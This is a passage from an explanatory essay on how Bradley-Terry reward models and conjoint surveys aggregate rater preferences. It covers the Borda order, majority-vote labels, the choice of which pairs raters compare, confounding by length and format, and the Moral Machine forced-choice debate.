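Halpern and colleagues trace the balancing condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on how to rate players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, and others rediscovered or restated it over the following decades. These early papers assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true of the players, in which case the Borda order is the order of their strength. A 2009 paper by Anderson and coauthors came closest to the modern version, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. The Bradley-Terry assumption is probably false in RLHF, and the result matters there because it shows what the scores measure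 when no single scale of quality explains the choices.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on comparisons, also produces the Borda order. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one follows that order.

### Five raters and four answers

The five voters from Abramson and colleagues' critique of the AMCE can also serve as raters. Here they compare four answers to the rent question, which differ in advice and tone. The advice corresponds to the candidate's party, with negotiating in place of Republican and refusing the increase in place of Democratic. The tone corresponds to the candidate's gender, with blunt in place of male and warm in place of female.

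Raters 1 to 3 care most about the advice and want the tenant to negotiate. Between two answers with the same advice, they choose the blunt one. Raters 4 and 5 care most about tone and want warmth. Between two answers in the same tone, they choose the one that says to refuse. If every rater judges all six pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit gives these scores, with the average set to zero:

| Answer | Original candidate | Votes out of 15 | Fitted score |
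|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, negotiate | Female Republican | 10 | 0.535 |
| Blunt, negotiate | Male Republican | 9 | 0.317 |
| Warm, refuse | Female Democrat | 6 | −0.317 |
| Blunt, refuse | Male Democrat | 5 | −0.535 |

The scores follow the vote totals, as the theorem requires. They also imply a prediction for each pair, which we can set beside the raters' actual choices:

| Pair | Actual share choosing the first answer | Predicted share |
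|---|---|---|
| Warm or blunt, both negotiate | 40% | 55% |
| Warm or blunt, both refuse | 40% | 55% |
| Negotiate or refuse, both warm | 60% | 70% |
| Negotiate or refuse, both blunt | 60% | 70% |
| Blunt negotiate or warm refuse | 60% | 65% |
| Warm negotiate or blunt refuse | 100% | 74% |

All six predictions are wrong, and for tone the model also gets the direction wrong. It predicts that 55% of raters will choose the warm version of the same advice, but 60% choose the blunt one. More data wouldn't help, because five million raters who divided in the same proportions would produce the same scores. The warm answer that recommends negotiation wins 40%, 60% and 100% of the votes in its three contests. The model predicts 55%, 70% and 74%, which add up to the same total apart from rounding. The unanimous win over the blunt refusal raises the warm answer's score. Each answer has only one score,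 so this also raises the warm answer's predicted share against the blunt answer that recommends negotiation.

This is the same reversal as in the AMCE, which would favour warm answers by about 7 percentage points, just as it favoured women. The fitted model adds 0.22 for warmth whatever the advice, and 0.85 for negotiation whatever the tone. A developer who reported from the model that most raters like a warm tone would make the same mistake as a political scientist who reads the AMCE as a majority preference.

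The parallel is imperfect because the theorem fixes only the order of single answers. The fitted score is a nonlinear function of the Borda score, so averages over many answers can behave differently. With a larger and less symmetrical set of answers, a feature might raise the average Borda score but lower the average fitted score.

Instructions can divide raters just as tastes do. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged about half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and a reward model trained on all of them has no input to distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole. They then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, and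 the model trained on harmlessness did so for 4%. The combined model did so for 25%. On ordinary prompts, it predicted which answer raters had found more helpful 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model and 50%, or pure chance, for the harmlessness model. The combined scores represent neither set of instructions. (The same paper proposes reward models that output a distribution of scores, so that conflicts of this kind remain visible.)

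### Taking a majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects show each pair to several raters and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority votes as noise. Fitting a reward model to the resulting labels produces a different ranking, the one given by the Copeland rule, which orders answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

With the five raters, the blunt answer that recommends negotiation beats all three others. Its warm counterpart beats two, the blunt refusal beats one, and the warm refusal beats none. Raters 1 to 3 rank the answers in this same order. A reward model fitted to these labels would correctly put the blunt version of each piece of advice ahead of the warm one.

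It would also contain nothing from raters 4 and 5. They could reverse every choice without changing any label, because raters 1 to 3 always agree and outvote them. A 5–0 vote gets the same label as a 3–2 vote. The size of the scores also loses its meaning. These labels fit a ranking perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, and the final gaps depend on when the developer stops training or how heavily they penalise large scores.

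Most pairs are never labelled by a panel of raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison. However, when a pair has only one label, the majority of its labels is one person's choice. If one of the five raters, picked at random each time, labelled each of the six pairs, all six labels would match the majority of the five only about 8% of the time.

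### How training a policy magnifies a small gap

Even a lead of 0.22 points can greatly change how often a language model gives each answer once a developer trains it on the scores. This training weights each answer's old probability by exp(score / β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes each of the four answers a quarter of the time. With β at 1, training raises the warm answer that recommends negotiation to 39% and its blunt counterpart to 31%. With β at 0.1, the two refusals almost disappear, and the model gives the warm version 90% of the time and the blunt version 10%, even though three of the five raters prefer the blunt version.

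*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained in this way as falling between the unaligned pretrained model and a model that always gives the answer with the highest win rate. A lower β moves the policy towards the second model.

The starting model still affects which answers are most common after training. If it wrote the blunt version 20 times as often as the warm one, then with β at 0.1 the finished model would still write the blunt version about twice as often, even though training had favoured the warm one. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that the Borda order determines which answers gain most relative to their starting frequency, not which end up most common. So a researcher can't infer the raters' ranking from a trained model's answers without knowing what the model wrote before training.

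### When the score reverses a unanimous preference

The five-rater fit reverses the majority's preference on tone but keeps the one preference that all five raters share. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that with unlimited data and free scores, the fit preserves every ordering on which all raters agree. Suppose every rater prefers A to B. Any rater who prefers B to some other answer also prefers A to that answer, so A does at least as well as B against every other answer, and it beats B in their direct comparison. A therefore has the higher Borda score and the higher fitted score.

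Lin and Brown focus on safety, where people with different goals may still want to avoid the same dangers. They tested this in simulated control tasks, in which users wanted a moving figure to go at different speeds or in different directions but all wanted it to stay within the same limits. One group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The fitted reward still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it scored what the larger group wanted too highly.

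In a working reward model, the scores aren't free. All of them come from the same parameters, so a change that improves one score alters others. Ge and colleagues studied a simple version of this. A language model turns each answer into a list of numerical features, and the developer fits one weight per feature, so that the score is a weighted sum. They proved that such a linear reward can put B above A even though every rater prefers A. It can happen even if each rater's own preferences are also weighted sums of the same features. The result holds for the logistic loss and for a wide class of similar ones. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but they report that correcting it leaves the theorem standing.)

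*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the mechanism with an example that has only one rater, so the preferences are necessarily unanimous. For illustration, suppose the two features are detail and caution, and the rater gives detail a weight of 0.5 and caution a weight of 1. The squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
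|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers A to C and C to B, but the fitted scores put C last. The best fit has a weight of almost 1 on detail and only 0.06 on caution. If the developer used the rater's own weights, scaled to the same limit, all three pairs would be in the right order, but the total loss would rise from 1.34 to 1.68. Answer A is far from the other two, so a large weight on detail greatly reduces the loss on two comparisons. Answers B and C are nearly alike, so putting them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

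Developers rarely fix the size of the weights like this, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect. If some raters prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large score gap in either direction makes some of the recorded choices very unlikely under the model, which raises the loss and so keeps the weights moderate. Hollender and Kraiczy liken this limit to a budget whose allocation depends most on comparisons between very different answers and comparisons of a common type. In Ge and colleagues' example, two camps disagree about three well-separated answers, each of which has a near copy. Both camps prefer one of the copies to its original, but the weights that best fit the large disagreements give the original the higher score.

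A more flexible reward model doesn't rule this out. Hollender and Kraiczy prove the same failure for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. Their proofs add enough answers to exceed the model's flexibility, using four for a linear reward and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. The proofs show that some set of comparisons leads to a reversal for each of these models, but not that such sets are common. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, which makes the model more flexible than the linear theory assumes.

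Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a fitted reward reverses raters' preferences, using a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a debated topic. A linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss to 500 such questions reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Some of the majority reversals would have occurred even if each statement could be given any score, because the Borda order can go against a majority, but the unanimous reversals would not. Linear weights fitted by a method designed to respect both kinds of preference reversed only 0.4% and 1.7%, so fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss missed better weights that were available. These figures describe rankings used in the fitting, so they don't show how either set of weights would do on new statements.

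Ge and colleagues prove that every linear method that uses only majority labels will reverse a unanimous preference in some cases. Fitting a linear reward to these labels reproduces the majority's ranking whenever there is one that a linear reward can express. But sometimes a linear reward has to reverse at least one majority preference, and the labels don't show which preferences were unanimous. Their own method fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the best Copeland score among those that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference.

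Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "raters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where such principles guide the comparisons. If the principles are helpfulness and avoiding toxic language, a reversal means that the less helpful and more toxic of two answers gets the higher reward.

### What speaks for the Borda order

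The Borda order can be a sensible way to choose an answer, even though it is a poor guide to what most raters prefer. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. All five raters put the warm answer that recommends negotiation first or second, whereas raters 4 and 5 put the blunt one last. A developer who has to give everybody the same answer could reasonably pick the warm answer, as long as nobody concludes that most raters prefer warmth.

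Maura-Rivero and colleagues judge a similar case differently. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third, and two people rank red first, green second and blue third. If each person votes once on every pair, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find it counterintuitive that red should win when a majority ranks blue first. But two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so red is a good choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid displeasing anyone.

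The same tendency can reward blandness. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Favours short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the other two lengths. But if readers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer the medium summary to each alternative 50.3% of the time, so it comes first in the Borda order. Choosing either of the other lengths would raise the average but give two of the three groups a summary they value at 0.

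The Borda order also takes some account of intensity, in the limited sense political scientists give the word. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is the average of its percentile positions in the raters' individual rankings. If raters 4 and 5 had ranked the blunt answer that recommends negotiation third instead of last, it would have gained two votes, for a total of 11, and overtaken the warm version with 10. The majority labels would have been the same either way, so a reward model fitted to them couldn't reflect how low the two raters had ranked it.

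A percentile measures how many answers a rater likes less, regardless of how much less. An answer therefore ranks last whether the rater finds it slightly worse than the rest or dangerous. When there are only two answers, the Borda order reduces to a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, while a minority depends on that information. The fitted scores are higher for answers that leave it out, although including it would do more good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't regard this insensitivity to the strength of preferences as purely a fault, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

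A minority can also lose all influence on the order. If raters who think like 1 to 3 supplied more than two-thirds of the comparisons, the fitted order would exactly match theirs, and the choices of raters who think like 4 and 5 would no longer affect it. At 60% they are just below that threshold, which is why the warm answer can still come first. Lin and Brown prove that such a threshold exists for any finite set of options. It applies to a group's share of the data, so a small minority of raters can cross it by labeling enough pairs.

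## Choosing which pairs raters see

The choice of pairs can change the scores even if every rater labels the same number of pairs and nobody's preferences change. A Borda score is the chance of beating a random opponent, so it has no definite value without a comparison distribution, which specifies the possible opponents and how often each one appears. Conjoint researchers write this distribution down when they design a survey, but developers of language models often let it depend on which answers the model produces.

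### Two changes to the five raters' task

When the five raters judged all six pairs of answers to the rent question, warm answers got fitted scores 0.22 higher than blunt ones, even though three of the five raters prefer the blunt version of any given advice.

Suppose the developer now shows them only pairs of answers that give the same advice. That leaves two pairs, and three of the five raters choose the blunt answer in each. The fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(3/2), or about 0.41 in favour of bluntness. The sign has flipped and now matches the majority's preference. However, the scores no longer show which advice the raters prefer. No pair connects the answers that recommend negotiation with those that recommend refusal, so the developer could add 10 points to both negotiation answers without changing any prediction for these pairs.

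Mixtures of the two designs give results in between. Same-advice pairs make up a third of the full set. If the developer shows them more often than that, the warm answers' lead shrinks. It reaches zero when same-advice pairs make up half of all comparisons, and above that share the blunt answers lead.

Both signs are correct. In the original version with political candidates, men get 60% of the five voters' votes when the candidates are from the same party, as in a primary election, and 40% when they are from different parties. Someone advising a party on whom to nominate would want to know both figures.

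For the second change, the developer goes back to showing every pair but drops the blunt answer that recommends refusal. Dropping it looks harmless because all five raters rank that answer third out of four.

| Answer | Votes with all four answers (out of 15) | Votes without the blunt refusal (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, negotiate | 10 | 5 |
| Blunt, negotiate | 9 | 6 |
| Warm, refuse | 6 | 4 |
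| Blunt, refuse | 5 | – |

When one of the four answers is left out, the blunt answer replaces the warm one in first place. The warm answer had beaten the missing answer by five votes to none, and the blunt answer had beaten it by three to two, so the warm answer loses five votes and the blunt answer only three. The blunt answer now leads by 0.27 in the fitted scores. If a language model starts out writing the three remaining answers equally often, training it on these scores with β at 0.1 makes it give the blunt answer 93% of the time. With all four answers, the same training made it give the warm answer 90% of the time.

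### Unrealistic candidates and a missing gender effect

Most conjoint experiments draw every attribute value with equal probability. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai's *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used this uniform distribution and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice. The inventors of the AMCE had suggested the uniform distribution as a default.

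The default can produce strange candidates. In an experiment by Ono and Burden, 1,583 Americans each chose ten times between two candidates with 13 attributes, sometimes for Congress and sometimes for president. Two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or pro-choice. Of the 296 Republicans who sat in the 115th Congress, de la Cuesta and colleagues could classify one as pro-choice and two as neutral. They then estimated what the effect of being a woman would be if the candidates for Congress had resembled actual members:

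| Candidates resemble | Effect of being a woman, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination equally | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Republicans in Congress | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Democrats in Congress | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

Ono and Burden concluded that voters discriminate against women who run for president but not against women who run for Congress. But when the candidate profiles are realistic, women running for Congress are at a disadvantage as Republicans and have an advantage as Democrats.

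The two lower rows are less certain than their intervals suggest, because they come from simulated experiments. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted the original choices with a model that allowed the effect of each attribute to depend on every other attribute, then used it to simulate choices between realistic candidates. The intervals show how precise a new experiment could be if that model were right. When they reweighted the original choices instead, the effects had the same signs but the intervals were much wider. For congressional and presidential candidates combined, both intervals included zero.

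The profile distribution changes an AMCE only if the attribute's effect depends on the candidate's other attributes (or the opponent's) and the realistic distribution differs from the one in the experiment. For presidential candidates, gender interacted little with anything else. Its estimated effect was −2.42 points with uniform profiles and stayed similar with realistic ones, although the realistic profiles were just as far from uniform.

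An effect near zero can therefore mean that an attribute doesn't matter or that its effects cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) describes a way to tell these apart. The researcher trains a machine learning model to detect any influence of gender on the choices, including influences that depend on other attributes. The researcher then redraws every candidate's gender at random many times, keeping everything else the same, and checks whether the real data show more influence than the redrawn data. The real data showed more influence in Ono and Burden's experiment, so gender mattered to voters in congressional races too. The test needs no assumptions about how people choose, but it doesn't show whom the attribute helps or by how much.

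### Choosing a baseline

An AMCE also compares an attribute value with a baseline value that the researcher picks. The choice of baseline causes little trouble within a single group of respondents, but it can make comparisons between groups misleading. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) shows this with examples from published articles.

Suppose that two groups of raters choose between answers in three tones, each of which appears a third of the time. The figures are the share of appearances in which raters chose an answer with that tone:

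| Tone | Younger raters | Older raters |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 40% | 30% |
| Neutral | 50% | 60% |
| Warm | 60% | 60% |

Younger and older raters chose warm answers equally often, but older raters chose neutral answers more often and blunt answers less often. The measured effect of warmth therefore depends on the baseline. With blunt as the baseline, the effect is 20 points for younger raters and 30 for older ones, so older raters seem to like warmth more. With neutral as the baseline, it is 10 points for younger raters and zero for older ones, so younger raters seem to like warmth more.

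Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting the percentages, which they call marginal means, and a single test of whether the groups differ on the attribute at all. Neither depends on a baseline. Marginal means still depend on the comparison distribution, because the 60% for warm answers would change if fewer of the competing answers were blunt. Developers who fit a separate reward model to each group of raters have the same problem. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a higher score for warm answers in one group's model may reflect only how that model scores everything else.

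### Many wordings of the same answer

A survey researcher can list every profile that might appear. But answers to a prompt come from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such models tend to produce a few substantive answers in many wordings. Each wording counts as a separate option in the comparison set.

This can change the order of the five raters' answers. Suppose the language model writes the warm answer that recommends negotiation four times, in slightly different words, and each of the other three answers once. If raters split evenly between the paraphrases, each paraphrase gets 17.5 votes out of a possible 30. The blunt answer that recommends negotiation gets 18 and takes first place from the warm answer, because it is now compared with the warm answer four times and wins by three votes to two each time.

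Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a formal requirement. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer that is close enough to an existing one changes the existing scores as little as one likes and gives the two near-copies almost the same score. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty for large scores, fails this requirement. Their alternative gives each answer A a weight w(A) and minimises

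loss = −Σ w(A) × w(B) × P(A ≻ B) × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + a weighted penalty for large scores

where the sum runs over all pairs in both orders. The weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies nearer to A than to any other answer in the set. An answer in a crowded region gets a small weight, and an answer with no close neighbours gets a large one.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with points on a unit square. Three answers sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. When a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), the copy gets 39.5% and the original keeps 2.5%, while the first two answers get 34% and 24%. Together, the near-copies have 42% of the weight, only slightly more than the original had alone. With such weights, the fitted scores follow a weighted Borda order, in which beating an opponent counts in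 proportion to that opponent's weight. If the four paraphrases of the warm answer share a quarter of the total weight and each of the other answers has a quarter, the warm answer returns to first place.

They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-duplicates, after which descriptions about art did. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues say this single case doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. Their theorem also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but developers often generate a new pair for each comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers and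 comparing the groups.

The weights depend on how closeness is defined. In the Paris experiment, it was the distance between embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The space of possible answers was a high-dimensional cube, and most points in it probably don't correspond to any description of Paris that anybody would write. The theorem also requires raters to value neighbouring answers almost equally. Two answers to the tenant could be identical except that one gives 30 days' notice and the other 60. Most embeddings would place them very close together, even though the notice period is what matters to the tenant. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with the task of defining similarity.

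There is also a case for leaving the duplicates in. A developer who wants answers that beat what the current model usually writes should count common answers more often, because new answers will usually be compared with those. Weighting makes more sense when the developer wants to learn what raters prefer, since how often a model produces the same answer isn't evidence of their preferences.

### When length, layout and content vary together

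Even with a sensible mix of rivals, comparisons may not show which feature raters rewarded. In the rent example, one answer was short and the other was long and came with a letter. Suppose every long answer in the data includes a letter, no short one does, and raters choose the long answer 80% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.39. A reward model that gives 1.39 points for the letter and nothing for length fits these choices perfectly, and so does one that gives 1.39 points for length and nothing for the letter. But the first model would give a long answer without a letter 0 points, and the second would give it 1.39. The separate effects of length and the letter are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't determine them.

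Real features overlap less than that, but they overlap a great deal. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a website run by the French government where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They measured how a chatbot's odds of winning rose with each formatting feature, per standard deviation of the difference between the two answers. Each feature looks much weaker once the others are in the model:

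| Feature | Fitted alone | Fitted with the other formatting features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |

When they added length and measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure for bold text fell again, to 11%. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading any of these numbers as a feature's own contribution. It also isn't obvious that one should adjust for length at all, because a longer answer may be more complete, in which case the adjustment removes something that voters were right to reward. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th in the ranking. But comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted rankings measured ability any better, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions.

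Another option is to measure quality and include it in the model. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using 128,317 votes from Arena, a similar English-language site. An AI judge rated the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10, and their model of voters' choices included this rating along with length, formatting and tone. The model therefore estimates the effect of length among answers that the judge rated equally accurate. They found that users valued accuracy most. But the adjustment is only as good as the ratings. When a second AI judge rated a sample, the two agreed on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high in about 81% of cases. If longer answers are better in ways the judge missed, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of that extra quality.

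Sometimes length and quality overlap almost completely in the pairs raters see. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared ways of assessing the quality of AI output, the longer of two outputs was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of the human comparisons. Annotators chose the better output 66.9% of the time, which could mean that they recognised quality, preferred length, or both. The researchers then had a model write new, long outputs and asked the same annotators to compare them with the excellent ones. This still did not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance, because it's hard to add several hundred words to an answer without adding something a reader might value.

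### Changing one feature at a time

An experimenter can break the link between features by writing answers specifically for the comparison. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that were meant to differ in only one respect: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote an existing answer to strengthen the chosen feature.

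A model that rewrites a text also changes its phrasing and tidies it up, so comparing the rewritten answer with the original would have introduced a new confounder. They therefore had the model rewrite the new version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Any traces the rewriting model leaves should then be present in both answers. For each feature, they showed people 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair, and gave the same pairs to four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

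Reward models and people both favored lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. People chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time, whereas the commercial language models chose it in 75% to 85% of pairs. Averaged over all features, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because when people hardly care about a feature, the majority vote of three raters is close to random and no model could match it reliably.

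Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. A reward model could have learned to reward jargon from such imbalances, although annotators may have chosen those answers for something that tends to accompany jargon, such as expertise. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the people in the experiment had not labelled the training data.

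Rewriting can also change more than intended. One published example rewrites a sentence on the benefits of exercise to make it only wordier, but the new version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. The two versions therefore differ in content and vocabulary as well as length, and a rater who picks the longer one may want the added information rather than the extra length.

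Pairs like these correspond to the five raters' same-advice pairs. They show which version people prefer when everything else is equal, but not how much accuracy or relevance a rater would give up for it. Measuring that trade-off requires varying several features independently, as in a conjoint experiment. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes free software that makes this practical for texts. The researcher defines up to six attributes with two to four values each, the program generates combinations in which the attributes vary almost independently, and a language model writes a short text for each combination. Some attributes can govern the text's style instead of its content. Brauner tested the software with pictures of care robots and 55 participants, so we don't yet know how well it keeps other features of a written answer constant.

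### The designer's options

Someone who plans to collect comparisons can choose among several distributions, and each suits a different purpose.

| What raters compare | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled from the language model | Raters judge the kind of answers that the model actually gives | Features vary together, and common wordings count more |
| Sampled answers, weighted by distinctness | Paraphrases no longer count as extra rivals | The result depends on a measure of similarity |
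| Every combination of features, equally often | Effects of different features can be separated, including in rare combinations | The average includes answers or candidates that nobody would meet |
| Combinations as frequent as in real life | The effect applies to the population of interest | The researcher needs data on that population |
| Versions that differ in one feature | A direct answer to what people prefer, other things being equal | No information about trade-offs |

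According to de la Cuesta and colleagues, a researcher who knows how often each full combination of attributes occurs can draw realistic combinations without further assumptions. One who knows only how common each single value is can draw the attributes separately, but must then assume that no three attributes interact. They also propose a mixed design, in which the attribute of interest is drawn uniformly and all others realistically. Developers could do something similar by sampling ordinary answers from a language model and having it rewrite a random half of them in a warmer tone. Where no real population exists, as with tax plans that no government has proposed, de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest trying several plausible distributions and checking whether the conclusion holds under each.

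A developer can split the budget between sampled and controlled pairs. Adding a few thousand controlled pairs would show whether a reward model has learned to favor length or flattery, provided the developer records the source of each pair. If the controlled pairs are shown enough times, they could also support a claim about what most raters prefer. The developer can later change how much each kind of pair counts, with some loss of precision, but can't recover judgments about pairs that nobody saw. If the five raters had judged only answers with the same advice, reweighting their choices wouldn't reveal whether they wanted the tenant to negotiate.

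## Reading one rater's choice as evidence of what that rater values

Suppose a rater reads two answers to the tenant that give the same advice, one warm and one blunt, and chooses the warm one. That choice alone doesn't show that the rater values kindness. The rater might have called the answers equal if the form had allowed it, or might choose the blunt one tomorrow. Even a rater who reliably picks warm answers may believe, on reflection, that tone shouldn't matter in legal advice. Carefully chosen pairs can separate warmth from length, but they don't resolve these difficulties.

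### When the form leaves out the answer people want

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three passengers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk. Visitors could not say that a factor should make no difference.

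The AMCE of being young was 49 percentage points. If every relevant scenario set young people against old ones, visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. Germany's 2017 ethical rules for automated driving prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues predicted a strong backlash the day a car sacrifices children, but they didn't argue that policymakers must follow public opinion on such distinctions.

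Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that a survey can hardly detect a wish for equal treatment if it doesn't offer that option. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. In the version that forced a choice, 87.7% said cars should save women rather than men. In the version that also let people say cars should treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose equality.

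Both results can describe the same people. Someone may think that a car should ignore sex but still choose to save the woman when forced to pick one, much as three of the five voters used gender only to decide between candidates of the same party. In forced-choice data, this person looks the same as someone who wants manufacturers to program cars to sacrifice men.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that people who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in their choices, and that the age effect would have vanished if everyone had done so. They also object that the survey's first two options mentioned killing, but the option of treating everyone equally did not. That option could just as accurately have been worded as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

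Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues calculate that the new wording lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Still, 53.1% chose instead to spare people who obey the law, so participants weren't choosing equality simply to avoid a decision.

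After 13 decisions, users of the website could also open a page with one slider for each factor, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users whose positions Awad and colleagues report, the most common position for sex and fitness was the midpoint, as Bigman and Gray would expect. The most common position for age was not the midpoint, although about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. For social status, users had favoured people of high status in their decisions but favoured equality on the sliders.

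The two sides therefore agree about gender and disagree about age. The sliders may have understated the wish for equality, because each one started at a preference estimated from the user's forced choices. The pattern was the same among users who moved the relevant slider, but they may not have moved it far enough. Awad and colleagues also allow that the two methods might draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified."

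People who compare AI answers also use a neutral option when they have one. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. A model had written one answer in each pair with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. In 148 of 821 judgements, or 18%, participants called the two answers about the same. Without that option, the form would have recorded those 148 judgements as preferences.

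### How often people repeat their own choice

Choices can also fail to express a preference because people answer carelessly or can't make up their minds. The simplest check is to ask the same question twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, while repeating eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. Each respondent judged five pairs of profiles and then saw the first pair again, with left and right swapped. On average, 77% made the same choice both times (between 73% and 81%, depending on the study), compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

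Boredom probably doesn't explain this, because the figures exclude respondents who failed an attention check. Memory can't have inflated them much, since none of the 9,472 respondents across the surveys reported noticing a repeated question. Conjoint questions are hard to answer consistently. When Clayton and colleagues repeated a survey after about a week, 79.5% of conjoint choices matched, compared with 87% to 97% of answers to ordinary questions about party and policy.

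To find out what inconsistency does to the results, they assume that each respondent has a definite preference but reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

share of repeated choices that match = (1 − τ)² + τ²

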